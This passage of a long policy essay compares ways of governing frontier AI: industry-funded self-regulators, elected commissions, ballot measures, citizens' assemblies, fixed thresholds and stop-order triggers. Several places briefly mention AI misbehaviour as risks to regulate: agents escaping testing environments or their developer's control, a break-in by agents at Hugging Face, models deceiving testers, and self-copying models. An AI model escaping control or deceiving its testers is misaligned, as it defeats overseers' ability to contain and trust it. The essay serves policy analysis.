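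n − 1 > (1 − c)n, which means c > 1/n

| Clients | Chance of discovery needed to keep the regulator honest |
|---|---|
| 20 | more than 5% |
| 5 | more than 20% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 1 | no chance is high enough |

Competition among private regulators might work well in an industry with thousands of firms, but the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. Three or four competing regulators would have two or three clients each. To deter them from approving improperly to keep a client, the government would have to catch a third to a half of improper approvals, and because disasters are rare, it would have few chances to notice one. It could add fines to the loss of the licence, or assign regulators to developers so that an unhappy client could not leave, though assignment would give up much of the competition.

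A single compulsory body avoids this problem, but the firms can still influence it through its board. If FINRA's 10 industry governors vote together, they need only two of the 12 public governors for a majority. Nguyen and colleagues also worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' outside interests change over time and lead the board away from the public's priorities.

Thomas expects rivalry to help because, for any rule, some developer will gain from strict enforcement against the others. This may be true in a single case, but a handful of companies that meet every month, each expecting to need a favour eventually, could learn to go easy on one another. Thomas's rule for appointments makes this easier. He wants every new independent governor to have majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, so that the industry will respect them.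 The industry governors could use that rule to reject anyone likely to be troublesome.

He would also collect the money from companies that sell computing power instead of from AI developers, within limits Congress would set. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its share. The separation is incomplete, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop AI models.

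Nguyen and colleagues would divide the money by purpose. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of its money could influence the definition of "safe". Research and civil-rights organisations would conduct the evaluations. Developers would have to promise several years of funding and access together, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Somebody would still have to fund the standards. If Congress did, the annual budget problem would return, though for a much smaller sum, because writing a standard costs far less than running thousands of tests on expensive chips.

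### Keeping the results secret

FINRA's inspectors look at trades and customer accounts, whereas an AI tester may discover a new way to attack a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. They add that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

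If intelligence agencies respond by controlling the body closely, it could become an extension of them without their usual protections. If they stay away, its testers may not examine the most dangerous abilities, and a foreign government might discover them first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a small group of cleared intelligence staff who would tell the testers about threats but not write the tests. The body would publish general ratings, give the developer confidential findings and classify only the dangerous details. Nguyen and colleagues want these categories settled before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

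Secrecy also weakens the usual defence against capture. If a body funded by developers approves a model and classifies the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was sound or a favour to the developer. Allied governments would have the same problem, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that those governments would accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards in any case. The researchers would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups, which would help with trust but increase how many people need access to the secrets.

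### The drift towards government control

Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that self-regulation will not last. In the 1930s Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Failures of self-regulation later came to light, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change private rules and to enforce the law itself. The private bodies still did much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decided how they did it.

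The Consolidated Audit Trail is a huge database of stock market activity that regulators use to investigate manipulation. An organisation overseen by FINRA operates it, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, and the industry has fought for years over who should pay. On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control and to cover its own costs with money from Congress. The episode suggests that industry funding may not prevent budget fights, although a database is much narrower in scope than a regulator.

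Frazier thinks some of this drift was justified. A private body that can keep a company out of the market holds a power people normally expect a government to have, and the Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate it. But each added approval and appeal makes the body slower and more like the agency it was supposed to improve on. An AI regulator would face this pressure early, because blocking one model could cost a company billions of dollars.

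He would split the work among several private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. The bodies could test models and write standards, but a government agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to stop a release. Specialist bodies would probably find good supervisors more easily than one general body would. But a single frontier model can write malware and discuss biological viruses, so its developer would have to satisfy all of them. An agent that escapes from its testing environment would not clearly fall under any of them.

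### Independence from politicians and from firms

Thomas's best argument for a private board is that the president cannot dismiss it. He believes the heads of so-called independent agencies lost this protection through the Supreme Court's recent rulings. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

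But in Thomas's design, the supervising agency approves the rules and the budget and can veto new board members, and the president controls that agency. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons, invite public comment and face court review when it changes a rule. These requirements would make interference slower and more visible, but they would not have stopped the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic in June 2026. The department could have sent its letter even if a private body had already certified Fable as safe.

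The board would gain some independence from politicians but become somewhat dependent on firms, and the extent of each would vary a lot with its design. Compulsory membership and a fixed levy reduce the risk that firms will use their funding to influence the board. Letting each firm choose its auditor increases the risk of influence, much as aircraft makers' employees can face pressure when they certify their own company's planes. The authority that the three companies planned in September would have been independent of the White House mainly because the White House had no part in it, and its founders could presumably have closed it.

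One of those founders, Amodei, evidently wants more than a private body. On 30 November he asked Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A private body could then hire the testers and report that a model had failed, but an official, under pressure from the developer's customers and lobbyists, would still have to decide whether to halt its development.

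## The case for elected and citizen-chosen oversight

Voters could elect the official who decides whether to halt a model, in an election on that issue alone. They could also set some limits themselves by ballot, or leave those limits to citizens chosen by lottery. No country has an elected regulator for frontier AI, and none of the bills and frameworks in Crowell & Moring's survey of November 2026 would create one. Even Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence, proposes an independent agency. The case for elected oversight must therefore draw on general theory and on how people have voted about data centres, the most visible part of the AI industry.

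### Four designs

| Design | Who decides | On what information | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission elected for this task alone | Its members, by majority | Tests by its own staff, including secret results | The commission reverses itself, or voters replace its members |
| Dedicated committee of the legislature | Its members, though their bills need a vote of the whole legislature | Testimony, subpoenaed documents, classified briefings | The legislature passes another law |
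| Binding ballot measure | Voters | News, campaign advertising and an official summary | Voters hold another ballot, or the legislature amends the measure if the law allows |
| Citizens' assembly | Perhaps 50 to 150 people drawn by lot | Briefings from experts over several weekends | The government rejects the advice or convenes a new assembly |

Only the elected commission could hold all the powers that controlling frontier AI might require, from setting standards to stopping a training run. A congressional committee can demand documents, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it cannot overrule an official on its own, so it could not block a model. Ballots and assemblies are too slow to judge individual models and are better suited to deciding on a general limit, such as a ban on AI systems that design their successors.

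The United States has no national referendum, and an elected federal commission would probably need a constitutional amendment because the Constitution sets out how federal officers are appointed. A state could act sooner. California, where most of the leading American AI laboratories have their headquarters, already lets citizens put laws on the ballot.

### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose testers agree that a model would save 500 lives through better medicine, but has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The disaster's expected death toll is 100, so someone who cares only about the average would release the model, while someone who thinks a disaster on that scale is worse than a million separate deaths might refuse.

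Kagan thought experts had no special authority over such choices and would have left them to the president. Supporters of elected oversight add that the people who bear a risk should consent to it. A doctor may not perform a dangerous operation without the patient's consent, even if she thinks it would help him. The profits from a frontier model go mostly to its developer, but a virus designed with the model's help could kill people who had never used the model or heard of the company.

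Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, so a majority vote has to serve as a substitute. This substitute is imperfect because the losing side has not consented, and children, foreigners and future generations have no vote. But an appointed agency doesn't seek the consent of any of these people either.

### One vote for many issues

A citizen has one vote to choose a representative who will decide hundreds of questions. In *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives*, Besley and Coate (2008) show that policy on a particular issue can therefore differ from what most people want, even when candidates compete hard for votes. Letting citizens vote on the issue separately, or "unbundling" it, brings policy closer to their wishes, though Besley and Coate attach important caveats.

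In a hypothetical electorate of 100 people, 70 want strict limits on AI, but everyone cares more about the economy. One candidate opposes the limits but has the more popular economic policy.

| | Prefer her economic policy | Prefer her opponent's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want strict limits on AI | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Oppose them | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Suppose a candidate who favors lax AI policy wins an election by 55 to 45. The country gets lax AI policy, even though strict limits would win by 70 to 30 in a separate vote on AI.

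Berry and Gersen (2008), in *The Unbundled Executive*, propose taking particular subjects away from the president and giving each to a directly elected official, such as an education executive or even a war executive. Most American states already elect an attorney general separately from the governor, and Berry and Gersen observe that these governments still function. They concede that hundreds of elected officials would be too many, and they put the probability of such a federal reform at "approximately zero".

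AI would be awkward to assign to a separately elected commission because it overlaps with defense and foreign policy. The commission might forbid a model that the Pentagon wanted, or tighten a limit while the president was offering to relax it in talks with China. Voters would then have both the commission and the president to blame for one policy, which weakens the accountability that separate elections are meant to provide.

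### What voters did in November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose more restriction in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other counts differ slightly. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted at least 50 such measures over the whole year (cited in Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

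More than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Some banned data centres outright, while others paused construction for 180 days or capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Several required voters to approve a project before it could go ahead. Some of the measures were only advisory, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

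These votes are good evidence for the unbundling argument. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though the party's president strongly supported building more. In a town with a ballot measure, a voter could support the party and still vote against the data centre.

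They are much weaker evidence of what people want for frontier models. Only 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress, and Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. However, CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good, which is most voters, tend to oppose data centres.

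A cap on electricity can still limit training. Campaigners in Ohio want to put the usual cap, 25 megawatts, into the state constitution in 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about four times that, at roughly a kilowatt per chip. But the developer can build in another state, and National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will charge higher rents as new ones become harder to build. In that case, the vote would move the training run and enrich the owners of older sites without making any model safer.

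### When elections discipline officials

Whether voters should make decisions themselves or elect someone to make them depends on what voters and officials each know. *The Politician and the Judge*, a 2004 economics paper by Maskin and Tirole, compared decisions by voters, by officials who must seek re-election, and by officials whom voters cannot remove.

Their model has two decisions with an election in between. Each decision has two options, and the popular one is the option that voters think is probably right. The official knows which is really right, but she may not want what is good for voters. Four numbers determine what happens:

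- p is the chance that the popular option is right
- m is the chance that the official shares the voters' interests
- v is the value to her of staying in office, relative to the satisfaction of making the decision she prefers now
- q is the chance that voters learn before the election whether her first decision was right

Suppose voters learn nothing, so q is zero. If v is more than 1, the official chooses the popular option whatever she believes, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. She wins re-election and then does as she likes. If v is less than 1, she does as she likes from the start, and voters re-elect her only if her choice was popular, since a popular choice is some sign that she shares their interests.

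The table gives the average number of right decisions out of two when m is 0.7.

| Who decides | Popular option right 60% of the time | Popular option right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Official whom voters cannot remove | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Elected official who panders | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Elected official who cares more about the decision than the job | 1.44 | 1.57 |
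| Elected official whom quick feedback disciplines | 1.70 | 1.70 |

A politician who panders to voters is never the best choice, because her first decision is no better than the voters' own and her second is no better than that of an official they could not remove.

Feedback changes her behaviour. Suppose she shares the voters' interests but the right decision is unpopular. If she makes it, she gains satisfaction worth 1 and keeps her job only if voters find out in time that she was right, so her total is 1 + vq. If she does the popular thing, she keeps her job unless they find out that she was wrong, which is worth v(1 − q). She will pander when the second total is larger:

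v(1 − 2q) > 1

An official who does not share the voters' interests will nevertheless do what is right for them if

vq > 1

because the risk of losing her job then outweighs the satisfaction of getting her way. With v = 2, elections can discipline her if voters have more than an even chance of learning the truth in time. Pandering is possible if their chance is below one in four. Between those values, an official with other interests sometimes does the right thing, but only when it is also popular.

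### Slow feedback on AI

Voters get fairly quick feedback on Georgia's elected Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity, because they learn every month what their electricity costs. In November 2025 they removed two commissioners after Georgia Power had raised its rates six times in two years, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Such feedback may help explain why states with elected regulators have had lower residential electricity prices.

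Voters may never learn that an AI commissioner was wrong to release a dangerous model. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, and only a disaster would reveal her mistake. Elections would then discipline her only if she valued her job more than 1,000 times as much as the decision. But she may pander to voters if she values her job even slightly more than the decision.

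Pandering to voters could make limits too strict as easily as too lax. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners a year after the commissioners approved a data centre for Meta. The voters were punishing an unpopular decision, probably before anybody could measure its effects. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas also noticed the public mood. He had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some of them, and Abbott lost his election despite the announcement.

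An official who expects to follow public opinion also has little reason to study the problem. Maskin and Tirole show that she will spend her effort on polls instead of evidence, and conclude that appointed officials should make highly technical decisions. But they classify questions of basic values as "familiar", meaning that voters are likely to get them right. This suggests the same division of work as Alesina and Tabellini's criteria, except that voters themselves could set the standard.

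Maskin and Tirole also favour elected officials for the most important decisions. An official cares more about how history will judge a decision to go to war than a decision on a minor rule, so she is less tempted to sacrifice her legacy for re-election. A decision to halt the world's most powerful AI model might be important enough to have the same effect. But concern for her legacy helps only if she knows the right decision, and Maskin and Tirole's assumption that officials know it is generous for frontier AI.

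If independent evaluators published test results, near misses and serious incidents before each election, voters would not have to wait for a disaster to judge an elected commission. Maskin and Tirole suggest that such evaluators should not face re-election themselves, because they would be tempted to pander too. An elected commission would therefore still need some staff who are insulated from elections.

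Even a well-informed majority may treat a minority badly. A ban on a medical model could seriously harm a few thousand patients while slightly reassuring everyone else. Maskin and Tirole find that unelected officials do best when the majority is likely to impose large losses on a minority, so people harmed by an AI limit would need the right to appeal to a court.

### The dispute over a committee

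Congress could start by creating a committee devoted to AI, which needs no constitutional amendment. In October 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, declined to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both houses, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee.

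More than two dozen House members have joined the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. The caucus plans to assess serious incidents quickly and advise Congress, but as an informal group it cannot compel a company to answer its questions.

The chairs of existing congressional committees have a selfish reason to object to a new AI committee, but AI does affect the armed forces, trade, energy and employment, which their committees already cover. A new committee would mostly hold hearings unless it had authority over legislation, which might make it strong enough to resist the president. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had that authority from 1946 to 1977, and the law required the executive to keep it fully informed about a highly secret programme. Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of nuclear power, and members of an AI committee could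 grow similarly attached to the industry they oversaw.

A committee also does little to let voters judge AI policy separately from the rest of a candidate's platform. Its members each answer to a single state or district, where most voters will be focused on other issues.

### Citizens drawn by lot

A voter who casts one of 150 million ballots has almost no reason to read a technical report. A member of a 100-person assembly chosen by lottery has more reason to study the question, because she has real influence and is paid to spend several weekends on it. She also doesn't have to finance a campaign or seek re-election. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, she resembles an official whom voters cannot remove, but the lottery makes her more likely to share the public's interests than someone chosen by a president or an industry.

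Experience with assemblies on AI is limited. In 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought 60 randomly chosen residents together for three weekends. They heard from experts and wrote non-binding recommendations.

Other exercises have concerned how a model should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) mentions "alignment assemblies", which the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has tested. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them online. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. The participants did not deliberate together, so the exercise was closer to an interactive survey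 than to a citizens' assembly.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should have a say much earlier, starting with whether to build a particular system. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight to give each group's views, but they do not design one. Neither the Belgian panel nor Anthropic's exercise gave citizens the power to stop a model.

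Whoever convenes a citizens' assembly can influence it by choosing the question and the experts, and a government can ignore a result it dislikes. Ireland reduced the second problem on abortion by holding a referendum after an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the law. An American state could do the same with a limit on AI. The referendum would give the result legal force, and voters would have a considered recommendation to read before they decided.

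### Secrets and campaign money

An elected commission can hire experts, as Arizona's Corporation Commission does, so lack of expertise is not a strong objection to one. Secrecy is a harder problem. If the commission blocks a model because testers found a new way to attack power stations, it cannot publish the details, so voters cannot judge whether the decision was right. It could publish the standard and whether the model passed, but voters would have to take the result on trust.

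A congressional committee is best able to handle classified evidence, since its members can receive classified briefings because of their office. Security checks on a citizens' assembly would take months and exclude some of the people drawn by lot, making the group less representative. An assembly is therefore better suited to choosing an acceptable level of risk than to hearing the evidence on one dangerous model.

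The companies could also try to sway the elections with money. Capital B reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, spent $474 million in 2026 on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favoured AI, the most any individual has given in one election cycle. Split across five seats on an AI commission, that would be about $95 million per seat. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Some industry money goes to the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

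Technology companies and their allies lost the votes on data centres almost everywhere, even though they outspent local campaigners by roughly 100 to 1. That spending figure comes from Data Center Resistance, an advocacy group with an interest in the comparison. But people can see a data centre and already had strong opinions about it. Few would know the candidates for an AI commission, so advertising might influence voters more in those elections. Congress could offer candidates public funding, but the Supreme Court's decisions on free speech would prevent it from capping what outside groups spend.

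### Would voters keep a promise?

Voters might enforce some limits that a government would abandon. In the earlier example, the government released a failed model because the benefit of 10 exceeded the harm of 8. The developer received the benefit while the public bore the harm, so a majority that owned no shares in the company would block the model. The developer would expect this and do the safety work.

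Like Rogoff's strict official, these voters would sometimes block a model that would benefit society as a whole. Their willingness to block a model also depends on who benefits. If customers received 9 of the 10, most voters might prefer to keep the product, and a developer could encourage that preference by giving the model away to millions of people before the test.

Elections also make enforcement less predictable. The developer in the example does the safety work only if it thinks the chance of a block exceeds 40%. If an election falls between training and release, and the stricter candidates have a 30% chance of winning, the developer will skip the work. If those candidates then win and block the model, society loses both the product and the safety work. Long, staggered terms would reduce this risk, but voters would have to wait longer to remove a bad commissioner.

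Campaign promises could make a limit more credible if politicians lost their jobs for breaking them. Maskin and Tirole find that binding promises can even reveal the right decision if candidates promise only what they believe in. If candidates will promise anything to win, binding promises commit them to whatever is popular.

A ballot measure is harder to abandon quietly. One community in Kansas passed a 10-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Only another public vote can lift the ban, so officials cannot relent even if a developer has already signed customers. In many places, state law protects projects that already have approval, which reduces the risk that voters will change the terms after a company has spent its money. But a 10-year limit on AI would outlast many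 generations of models, and voters would need to know in advance which dangers it should cover.

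## How much to fix in advance and how much to leave to judgement

Who controls frontier AI would matter much less if lawmakers knew in advance which dangers a limit had to cover. They could write the conditions into a statute, and a court could check whether a model met them, much as it checks whether a driver was speeding. Somebody has to decide later whatever the statute leaves open, so people have to ask whom they trust to do it.

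Economists describe the choice between fixed rules and judgement as a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Developers will believe that a fixed limit will hold because no official can relax it, but that also means no official can correct it if it is wrong.

### Limiting discretion on one side

A legislature can also give officials limited discretion. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does and is tempted to inflate. If everyone could see what the bank sees, the law could prescribe a response to each situation. Because they can't, a bank that wants to inflate can always claim that conditions require it.

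Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe found that, under fairly general assumptions, the best arrangement is to set a ceiling on inflation and let the central bank use its own judgement below it. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate, the lower the ceiling should be, and a bank under severe temptation should have no discretion. The ceiling works without anyone checking the bank's private information or keeping a record of its past claims.

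An AI official under commercial pressure will tend to approve models too early, so the equivalent for AI is a minimum amount of caution. In a simplified example, which is not their model, suppose the right testing time for a new model is between 6 and 16 weeks, every length is equally likely, and only the official learns the right one. Pressure from developers makes her cut the time by a certain number of weeks. The damage is the square of the error, so being wrong by four weeks is four times as bad as being wrong by two.

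| Weeks the official would cut | Average damage if she decides freely | Best legal minimum | Average damage with that minimum | Average damage if the law fixes 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 8 weeks | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 10 weeks | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 11 weeks | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Under mild pressure, an official who decides freely does better than a fixed rule, and setting a minimum improves the result further. If pressure would make her cut five weeks or more, the best minimum is so high that she never goes above it, so it works as a fixed rule. The official's knowledge also matters less when cases are similar. If the right time varied only from 10 to 12 weeks, a fixed rule of 11 weeks would do average damage of just 0.3.

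One of Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would have developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, and would let regulators extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Under the House bill on frontier AI, by contrast, an official may relax the rules by raising the computing threshold so that fewer models are covered, but may not lower the threshold.

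A one-sided limit helps only if lawmakers guess correctly which way the official will err. A minimum wait protects against officials who might give in to developers, and a maximum protects against a president who might punish a company he dislikes. A statute could include both and require a court's permission to go beyond the maximum.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is about as close as AI law has come to a fixed rule. It appeared in California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. During the debate over the bill, the threshold was slightly higher than any existing model had reached, and Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* predicted that GPT-5 would be the first OpenAI model to cross it. Recent state laws and a June 2026 federal draft use the same number, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier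 AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's policy framework, from the same month, used a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Suppose that better methods let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the computing needed the year before. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. A law aimed at that capability would start to miss new models that have it almost immediately if the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, and after a little more than two years if it were 10²⁵.

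A threshold in dollars can become outdated even faster. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments and other costs, but it is still far below $100 million.

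Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily. Winter and Bullock think the legislature probably added the cost threshold to assure start-ups that the law would never cover them. A fixed number made that assurance credible, but changing it would have taken a new bill. Congress is no faster than California's legislature, and only 27 federal bills became law in 2023.

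Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define a frontier model and revise the definition regularly. LawAI, a think tank, recommends using computing power as a first filter and then testing what the remaining models can do. It also wants the law to name someone to update the definition and give them enough information and expertise to do it. This division seems sensible, because counting operations is easy and excludes most models without dispute. But developers whose models are near the threshold will lobby whoever updates the definition.

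A law's wording can go out of date, as its numbers can. The EU's AI Act lets officials update many details, but the legislature itself decided to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock say this often makes it unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new one, and so taken on all the duties that come with one.

### The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill

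A statute can also define how much danger justifies a stop order. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026 would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would do over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

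Under this wording, a model that helped someone make a nerve agent would not qualify unless it had also escaped its developer's control. Neither would a model that helped a leader stay in power illegally, or one that caused a thousand separate frauds of $500,000 each. Requiring an imminent risk would also make it hard to stop a model whose main danger was that it could help build a more dangerous successor.

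Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed did damage on this scale. They may still have met the trigger, which depends on the risk of harm rather than the harm done. To apply the trigger to the break-in at Hugging Face, a judge would have had to decide what the agents might have done next.

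The trigger sets a number for how large the harm must be, but the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" leave the judge to decide how likely and how soon it must be. Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance of doing $900 million of damage and another has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $2 billion. The expected damage is $90 million from the first and $2 million from the second, but only the second could meet the trigger.

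The draft therefore moves much of the judgement from officials to a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators. Federal judges serve for life, which protects them from political pressure better than a fixed term protects an agency head, but they have no staff who can test a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as safe, so only Congress could fix a mistake in the trigger. He finds this indefensible when one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI systems might fully take over their own improvement in 2027.

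Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would then have to consider how a stop order would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. That omission is odd in a safety bill, even though a judge who had just found an imminent risk of catastrophe would presumably consider that harm anyway.

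The best defence of the draft comes from one of its milder critics, Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality* and considers the draft weaker than the House bill. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that emergency shutdowns and rulemaking are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic had some reason to worry about such abuse after June.

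Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, made a similar argument about abuse but accepted that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He said the threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that officials need to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes are irreversible. A law could address much of both concerns by letting officials stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge to confirm or cancel the order before it expired.

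Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, an official who couldn't meet the trigger might send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, although the draft forbids other agencies to suspend a model. A strict trigger restricts the government only if officials have no easier way to get the same result.

Anthropic has since proposed other triggers. On 15 October it suggested that California's attorney general could ask a court for a temporary suspension once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). OpenAI preferred requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat appears, which leaves the first decision with the developer. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*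 (2026) reports that by the end of November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training or use when a model's capabilities passed certain levels without a matching improvement in safeguards. Capability is a better trigger than an estimate of damage because testers can measure it before anybody gets hurt. But somebody has to choose the levels, and Anthropic found its own thresholds ambiguous when it tried to apply them.

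### Principles first, rules later

Regulators who don't yet know which precautions work may do better to start with general principles than with specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a specified protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear what developers must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change but cost more to enforce, and developers can't be sure they have done enough.

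Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build expertise. As knowledge improves, regulators would replace more of the principles with rules. The pace could differ between subjects, and some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators can probably specify how to protect model weights from theft sooner than how to detect that a model is deceiving its testers.

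This advice depends on several assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the right incentives to use them. They also assume that regulators, who have limited expertise and information, are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, since spotting a poor safety plan is easier than writing a good one. But a regulator with little information must rely on the developer's own account, and an official under pressure can accept a weak plan as "safe and secure" without visibly breaking any promise.

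The controlling body therefore has a harder job applying principles than applying rules. In the early years, when a new regulator is likely to be weakest, it would need its own experts and protection from both firms and politicians, and it would have to publish reasons for its decisions. Once the requirements had become specific, courts and auditors could handle much of the oversight, and it would matter less who ran the body.

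Winter and Bullock would wait longer before imposing substantive requirements. In an essay published in April 2026, before that summer's incidents, they argue that AI could transform society within ten years but that nobody can predict how. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to prepare to regulate competently by collecting confidential reports from developers, protecting employees who reveal dangers, testing models and recruiting experts, perhaps including a reserve corps of private-sector engineers for emergencies.

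Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of public money on it. Given what is at stake, they think a measure would be worth paying for even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. The burden on developers could be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

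This preparation would be useful whichever body ended up in control. Waiting to set limits is more questionable. As in the flood plain argument, developers who expect no limits will build with less care, and a government that later wants strict rules will have to apply them to finished models that already have millions of customers.

One of Winter and Bullock's own suggestions, the if-then commitment, would reduce this problem. It is a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a law might require a developer to keep a model off the internet once the model can copy itself to other computers without help. Developers would know the consequence years ahead, and the rule would burden nobody if the capability never appeared. Somebody would still have to decide whether the condition had occurred, but they would have much less power than an official who could also choose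 the consequence.

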